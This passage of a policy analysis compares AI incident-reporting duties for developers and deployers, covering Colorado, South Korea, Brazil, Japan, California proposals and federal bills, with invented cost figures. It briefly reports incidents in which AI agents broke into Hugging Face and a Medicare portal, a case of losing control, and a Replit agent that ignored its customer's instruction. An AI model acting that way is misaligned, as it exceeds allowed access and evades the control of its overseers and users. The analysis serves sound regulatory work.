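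SB 26-189 gives Colorado's Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work will take two-fifths of one full-time post. NHTSA expects to need the equivalent of three or four people just to screen crash reports. Colorado would have needed a larger budget if it had kept the notices and wanted somebody to investigate them.

### Financial companies, courts and public bodies

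Colorado's 2024 law deemed insurers compliant if they were subject to the state's existing insurance rules on algorithms, and banks compliant if a regulator examined them under equivalent AI rules that included regular audits. An insurer could therefore have discovered discrimination without having to report it to the Attorney General. South Korea, Brazil and Japan instead use existing oversight to obtain reports.

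*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the EU and 19 countries, including South Korea, Brazil and Japan, that host no frontier developer and so must govern models built by foreign companies they cannot license or tax. This gives them a practical reason to bind deployers, since a financial supervisor in Seoul can summon a Korean bank far more easily than a model company in California. Outside the EU, the paper found no binding duty in force that requires a model's provider to report serious incidents.

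| | South Korea | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | AI guidelines for the financial sector (2026) | Resolution 615 of the National Council of Justice (2025) | Guideline on government procurement and use of generative AI (2026) |
| Who reports | Financial companies | Courts | Public bodies and their suppliers |
| What they report | AI incidents that have occurred or may occur and could grow into a systemic risk | Adverse events involving generative AI | AI incidents |
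| To whom | The financial supervisor | Another state body | For public bodies, another part of government |
| Deadline | "Immediately" | 72 hours | None in hours or days |
| Legally binding | No | Yes, with corrective measures | No, but government buyers expect compliance |

Korean financial companies send their reports through the system they already use for other financial incidents. The guidelines are voluntary and set no penalty for not reporting, yet the study classes some of their provisions as enforceable, because a firm that disregards guidance from the supervisor that licenses it can expect questions at the next supervisory contact. The guidelines go further than most laws by requiring a report even when there is only a concern that an incident may occur. But they cover only incidents that could become systemic, which leaves out serious harms that don't endanger the financial system,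 such as a bank's software refusing loans to members of one ethnic group.

South Korea also has a binding general AI law, the Framework Act of 2025, but neither the act nor its main decree creates a channel for incident reports. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a further measure that might partly fill this gap for operators of the most powerful systems.

Brazil's resolution is stricter. It is one of only three reporting provisions in the study that state both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report, and the other two are EU law. If a judge's staff used a chatbot to draft a ruling and its output cited a nonexistent precedent, the court would presumably have 72 hours to report it. A law firm that made the same mistake would have no such duty, because the resolution governs only the judiciary. Brazil's general AI bill would also require some providers to report,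 but it has been before the legislature for more than three years.

Japan's guideline uses mandatory wording but is not law. A Japanese expert told the researchers that recipients of a ministry's guidance take it to mean "obey", and the government applies the guideline through bidding and purchasing. One of the guideline's two reporting provisions binds the government's suppliers, so an agency may obtain evidence from the company behind a system as well as from its own staff. This is the contractual solution discussed earlier, and the government is a large enough buyer to insist on it, whereas a dental practice could not demand the same terms from a software company.

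### What an existing supervisor saves

A bank usually has compliance staff and a contact at its regulator, and it already knows how to report an outage. To report AI incidents, it mainly has to add a category to a form and train staff to recognise such incidents. A haulage company that buys recruitment software would have to set up a reporting process from scratch.

In the invented example with 20,000 deployers and 90 extra reports, suppose that 4,000 deployers already have a supervisor and that incidents are spread evenly. These 4,000 would supply 18 of the extra reports, worth $9 million in total. At $3,000 each, their compliance would cost $12 million, a net loss of $3 million. If existing staff and forms cut the cost to $500 each, the total would fall to $2 million, a net gain of $7 million. The other 16,000 deployers would supply reports worth $36 million at a cost of $48 million.

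The $500 is invented, like the other figures, but the direction seems right. The authority also saves, because it already knows the firms and has powers over them. Mature financial rules can also make better use of reports than new AI rules do. Some require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause, which none of the AI instruments in the study does.

Having a supervisor doesn't ensure that a bank detects problems, however. Its staff may notice at once that a chatbot has stopped working but miss that a credit model has gradually become less accurate for older applicants. Checking for this kind of error would cost the bank extra, as it would any other organisation.

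### What sector rules leave out

A reporting system built for another purpose usually keeps its original trigger. Financial and privacy regulators typically ask for reports of service outages, data breaches and suspicious transactions. If an AI system causes serious harm without any of these, there may be no duty to report it. Regulators can adapt the trigger. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, and India's cybersecurity agency has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours. Both systems still serve their original subjects, so these changes cover AI-related fraud and hacking but not biased lending.

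Sector rules also do not cover organisations that have no sector regulator. The study sorts the sectoral instruments it found into nine fields, including finance, health, elections and the courts. Employment is not among them, although hiring is one of the main uses of AI that both Colorado and the EU set out to regulate. The haulage company would have nobody to report to under any of the three systems in the table.

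The differences between sectors are hard to justify when the technology is the same. For example, a Korean bank, a Brazilian court and a Japanese ministry could all use one company's model to summarise documents, and an update could make it leave out the last page. The court must report within 72 hours if this causes an adverse event. The bank is asked to report only if the error could spread through the financial system, and the ministry follows a guideline with no fixed deadline. Even within one country, separate supervisors could each receive a report and treat it as an isolated mistake. The study found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions whose job is to combine such reports.

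Another weakness of reporting within government is that when a court or ministry reports an incident to another public body, the government gains a record, but nobody outside it can check what happened next. Publishing anonymised summaries would help the public and other users of the same model.

For banks and courts, these gaps are a reason to keep the existing reporting channel and widen the range of events that must be reported, since the same staff and forms could handle reports of biased or inaccurate decisions. Employers and letting agencies are harder to reach because they are numerous, mostly small, and seldom have a supervisory body that asks about their software, so they lack a channel that could be extended cheaply. Colorado's simple requirement to notify the Attorney General would have covered them at little cost, but it would have relied on firms that had no duty to look for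 problems.

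## Proposals to widen or combine reporting duties

Colorado dropped its reporting duty for deployers in May 2026, and proposals since then have mostly focused on developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, reformers wanted developers to report more kinds of event. Researchers who also want reports from hospitals and employers have generally suggested making those reports voluntary.

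### Wider triggers for developers

In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered California's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. According to LawAI, he asked for a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the Hugging Face breach. The agency published its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. They include expanded incident reporting, independent testing and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

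In the announcement, the Governor of California promises baseline safety standards for "all AI developers". Taken literally, this would include Replit and the ten-person firm in the discharge-letter example, which have no duties under SB 53 because they train no frontier model. The announcement lists incident reporting separately, without specifying who would have to report, and doesn't mention organisations that use AI. If the legislature extended the reporting duty to all developers, California would receive reports from the firms that read customers' complaints, even if the customers had no duty to report.

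LawAI has proposed its own amendments to SB 53. They would make four events reportable whether or not anybody is harmed:

- unauthorised access to, alteration of or theft of the weights of an unreleased model
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

A single death or serious injury, or substantial property damage, would also be reportable if a model materially contributed to it through automated AI research or in one of the ways the law associates with catastrophe, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control. LawAI chose observable events because a developer can tell that its model has attacked a server but can't be confident whether the attack shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

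Developers would also report near misses and any other incident they considered important for public safety, public health or national security. LawAI argues that a developer can apply this last test without legal uncertainty because it depends on the developer's own opinion. But a developer with a relaxed view of risk would have little to report under it.

The amendments would also attach the duty to the developer instead of the model. A frontier developer would report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including small ones and those still in training. LawAI expects more efficient training to produce models that fall below the 10^26 threshold but are more capable than today's best. However, a company whose models all fall below the threshold would still have no duty to report.

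To address wilful blindness, LawAI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This goes further than NHTSA's notice standard, which doesn't require companies to look for crashes. Under such a duty, OpenAI would have had to justify taking two months to find the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. The meaning of "reasonable" would no doubt be disputed, but a regulator could begin by asking how long a developer keeps its logs, how often it searches them for attacks on outside systems, and who reads customers' complaints.

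Requiring developers to detect incidents could give them some of what deployers know without extending the law to deployers. To comply, a developer might add a licence clause requiring deployers to notify it of incidents, which it has less reason to do now. The model company in the discharge-letter example would still have nothing to report, because a wrong dose falls outside all of LawAI's categories.

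LawAI's proposed investigation powers are broader than its proposed reporting duties. Cal OES could compel records and testimony, and LawAI doesn't limit this power to developers' records. If an AI agent shut down a power company's network, Cal OES could presumably demand the company's logs. But only developers would have to preserve evidence for five years, so the power company might already have deleted them. Cal OES also couldn't start an investigation until somebody told it about a possible incident.

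The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is also limited to developers. It would require "certain artificial intelligence model developers" to report to the Secretary of Commerce. It appears to be the bill described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), under which developers of frontier models would report the models' dangerous capabilities. There is a good reason to leave deployers out of such a duty, since a developer can find out through testing that its model can help with a biological weapon, but a deployer such as a hospital has no reason to run such tests.

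LawAI's commentary on the Hugging Face breach helps explain why so many proposals bind developers alone. It justifies mandatory reporting as a way to close the gap between what AI companies and governments know about the technology. That argument is strong when the company knows about an incident and the government doesn't, but weaker when the company hasn't noticed the harm either.

### The federal bills

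Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would have required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal centre for AI standards. On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

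The July bill extended the duty to every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue, and shortened the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes some of the conditions. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does a loss of control. Deception still counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the 72-hour reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill.

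The next table shows how LawAI's amendments and the July federal bill would apply to the incidents discussed earlier, assuming that the developer knew what had happened and that the model was large enough for the bill to cover. The answers are inferences from the definitions, and those for the bill depend heavily on what "loss of control" means.

| Incident | LawAI's amendments | FRONTIER Act, July version |
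|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, as a cyberattack that also circumvented controls | Probably, as a loss of control |
| RubyGems | Probably, if the agents tried to steal credentials | Possibly |
| Medicare portal | Yes, as a cyberattack | Possibly |
| Replit | Probably not, because the agent ignored a customer's instruction and not its developer's controls | Possibly, if ignoring a customer counts as a loss of control |
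| Wrong dose in a discharge letter | No | No |

Either proposal would close much of the gap in California's law that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Whether they would cover the Replit loss matters little in practice, because Anthropic was unlikely to learn of it. Neither proposal would cover the wrong dose, even if it also applied to hospitals.

The July bill would give a duty to licensed verification organisations, which neither develop nor deploy AI. The largest developers would have to retain one to assess them continuously. If the organisation found a risk that might justify an emergency order against a model, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Department. A referral could expose a problem that a developer preferred to keep quiet, but the rule would apply to only about five companies.

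By early December Congress had two further proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

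These powers could improve reporting by developers. A regulator that can refuse to approve a company's next model has much more leverage over it than one that can seek a $1 million fine. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have questioned the decision in June to let the hacking test continue after an alert, but an evaluator based at a developer cannot observe harm where the system is used, such as harm to a hospital patient. The effect of liability is less certain. It gives victims a reason to come forward, but Arlen's work on corporate crime suggests it may also discourage a developer from looking for harm it would have to pay for.

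### State rules on deployers

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, so the federal bills also affect what states may require of deployers. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The July bill narrowed the override to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have displaced the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois but expressly left states free to regulate deployers.

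Under the July version, a state could therefore have required hospitals to report AI incidents but could not have kept its own reporting duty for frontier developers. A hospital would have reported to the state and a developer to the federal government, and officials in the two governments would have had to find out that both reports concerned the same model.

The exception for deployers would have been hardest to apply to a company that was both developer and deployer, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face breach. If a state had demanded a report from OpenAI as a deployer, OpenAI could have objected that the state was actually regulating a developer's incident reports.

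The latest revision largely removes this problem because, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. States could keep their duties on developers and add duties on deployers.

It may not always be obvious whether a state or federal law is stronger. For example, a state might require both developers and hospitals to report within 15 days, while federal law requires only developers to report, within 72 hours. The state law would bind more organisations but allow them more time. Congress could avoid this ambiguity by stating that a federal duty on developers doesn't affect state duties on anyone else.

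### One report for several authorities

If states keep their own laws, a developer may have to report the same incident several times. California can avoid this by accepting a federal rule in place of its own, but only if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, according to the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably meet this condition now, because it covers more events than SB 53 and has a shorter deadline. If California adopted LawAI's list, however, a federal law with no category for autonomous cyberattacks might no longer be equivalent, and developers would again have to file two reports under two definitions. A state that widens its trigger therefore makes it harder to combine its duty with a federal one, unless Congress widens the federal trigger too.

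Accepting a federal rule could also make it harder for California to compare developers' reports with the voluntary reports Cal OES receives from the public. Cal OES might need an agreement with the Commerce Department to see what a developer had said about an incident in California.

LawAI proposes letting Cal OES share reports with the federal government and with other states that protect the reports' confidentiality. Cal OES could also send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same vulnerability, and publish anonymised findings quickly when a matter is urgent. LawAI doesn't propose sending the confidential alerts to deployers. If an AI agent malfunctioned at one factory, another factory using the same agent would have to wait for a published finding or for the developer to pass on the warning. Alerting thousands of deployers would make leaks more likely, but Cal OES could tell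 them to switch off a function without revealing how to exploit it.

Authorities could also exchange reports internationally. Herbosch, writing for LawAI, notes that the EU AI Act allows European regulators to share some of the information they receive with American ones, and that OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting. Common definitions would make it easier to recognise when two countries have recorded the same incident. They would also repeat any omission in every country that adopted them, so a standard written only for frontier developers would leave out the same deployers in each one.

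### Voluntary reports from deployers

Several researchers propose requiring some parties to report and inviting others to do so. In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. Bommasani and colleagues also favour a mixture. The scheme by Gailmard and colleagues is the least demanding for deployers, because it requires core AI developers to report but leaves reporting by integrators and end-users voluntary. Under that scheme, Anthropic would have had to report the Replit case, while Replit and its customer could have chosen whether to do so.

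Wei and Heim studied nine incident reporting systems in safety-critical industries to work out when particular design choices are more or less appropriate, including where to set the threshold for mandatory reports and when to offer a voluntary channel. They don't prescribe one design for every case, so a legislature could use their findings to support either requiring hospitals to report incidents or letting them report voluntarily, depending on how serious it thought the incidents were.

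In a sense, California already has a mixed system, since deployers may report to Cal OES as members of the public. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal channel, also open to employees, but it omitted the whistleblower protections in the June draft. A mixed design will therefore change little unless it also gives deployers a reason to report and requires someone to read their reports. California could start by requiring Cal OES to review deployers' reports, as it must already review developers' reports.

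The invented example from earlier gives a rough benchmark for a voluntary scheme. In that example, deployers notice 90 incidents a year that developers miss. If they voluntarily reported a third of these, the authority would receive 30 extra reports worth $15 million. At NHTSA's estimate of $253 per report, this would cost deployers less than $8,000 in total, since firms with nothing to report would spend nothing.

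In the same example, a duty on the 2,000 largest deployers produced a net gain of $25.5 million. A purely voluntary scheme would do better only if deployers reported more than 51 of the 90 incidents, or about 57%. The net gain would rise to $30 million if the largest deployers had to report their 63 incidents and the others volunteered a third of their 27, which would give the authority 72 extra reports at a cost of about $6 million. By this arithmetic, it makes more sense to base reporting duties on an organisation's size than on whether it is a developer or a deployer.

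No one knows how many deployers would report voluntarily. Pilots use the American aviation reporting scheme heavily, but they know it exists and may need its protection one day. Car owners have much less reason to write to a regulator, and Ford drivers rarely complained to NHTSA.

Deployers have more to lose by reporting than car owners do. If a haulage company reports that its recruitment software rejects mothers, it also admits that it may have broken discrimination law. Herbosch suggests a "safe harbour" for AI providers, modelled on aviation, that would protect those who report from sanctions. In a milder version, the EU's AI Office would treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and would focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

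Legislators could extend either version of this protection to deployers, who arguably need it more. They would have to decide how much to forgive, since a company that found bias in its software last week and switched it off deserves more protection than one that kept using it for another year. They could protect companies from a regulator's fine and still let rejected applicants sue, although the prospect of lawsuits would deter some companies from reporting.

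### The risk of too many reports

Critics object that broad reporting duties can produce many reports but little useful information. A hospital that can be fined for failing to report an incident, but not for reporting a trivial one, may report every odd output from its software. The European Commission sought to avoid this problem when it proposed excluding small-scale infringements of fundamental rights.

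Vague definitions make the problem worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. If specialists in a well-established field cannot agree on what to report, a dental practice is unlikely to work out which AI incidents to report.

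The invented example can also show how much needless reports might reduce the duty's net gain. Suppose that each of the 2,000 largest deployers sends ten needless reports a year, adding 20,000 to the 63 useful ones. At $253 each, the needless reports cost the deployers about $5.1 million. If the authority's analysts work at the pace NHTSA expects of its own, screening these reports takes them about 13,750 hours. That is a year's work for seven people and costs roughly $1.5 million. The net gain from the duty falls from $25.5 million to about $19 million.

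The paperwork is affordable on these figures. The greater danger is that analysts would overlook the useful reports, which are only about one in 320. If they missed half of them, the net gain would shrink to about $3 million, and if they missed 60%, the duty would cost slightly more than it was worth. AI reports would probably also take longer to screen than crash reports. *Trust but Verify* treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Sorting will matter far more if deployers start reporting in large numbers.

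A law could reduce the flow of reports by sorting incidents by severity, requiring a prompt notice when somebody dies or goes to hospital and a monthly list of lesser harms. NHTSA already does something similar for robotaxis. The categories should depend on facts that the deployer can observe. For example, a nurse knows whether a patient was admitted, but not whether the error "demonstrates" anything about the model.

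Dropping the lower tier altogether, as NHTSA did for driver-assistance crashes that only led to a tow, would lose some early warnings. For example, fifty hospitals might each notice one wrong dose that a pharmacist corrected in time. No single case would justify a full report, but the authority could see from a monthly count that the same product was involved in all fifty.

A short first notice would make each report less work. The deployer could give the product's name, the date, the harm and a telephone number, and explain the cause later. This works only if the authority can ask for more information when a notice looks important. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, included no express power to do so. LawAI designed its proposed investigation powers for reports from developers, but they would also work well with short notices from deployers.

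Size limits address the remaining cost of having a procedure at all. This cost made a duty on small deployers so expensive in the invented example. As the letting agency in the Colorado example suggests, a limit based on the number of people a system affects would put the duty on more suitable firms than one based on headcount, provided that firms could work out the number without hiring a consultant. Vendors could often supply it, because many already charge by the number of applicants or patients processed.
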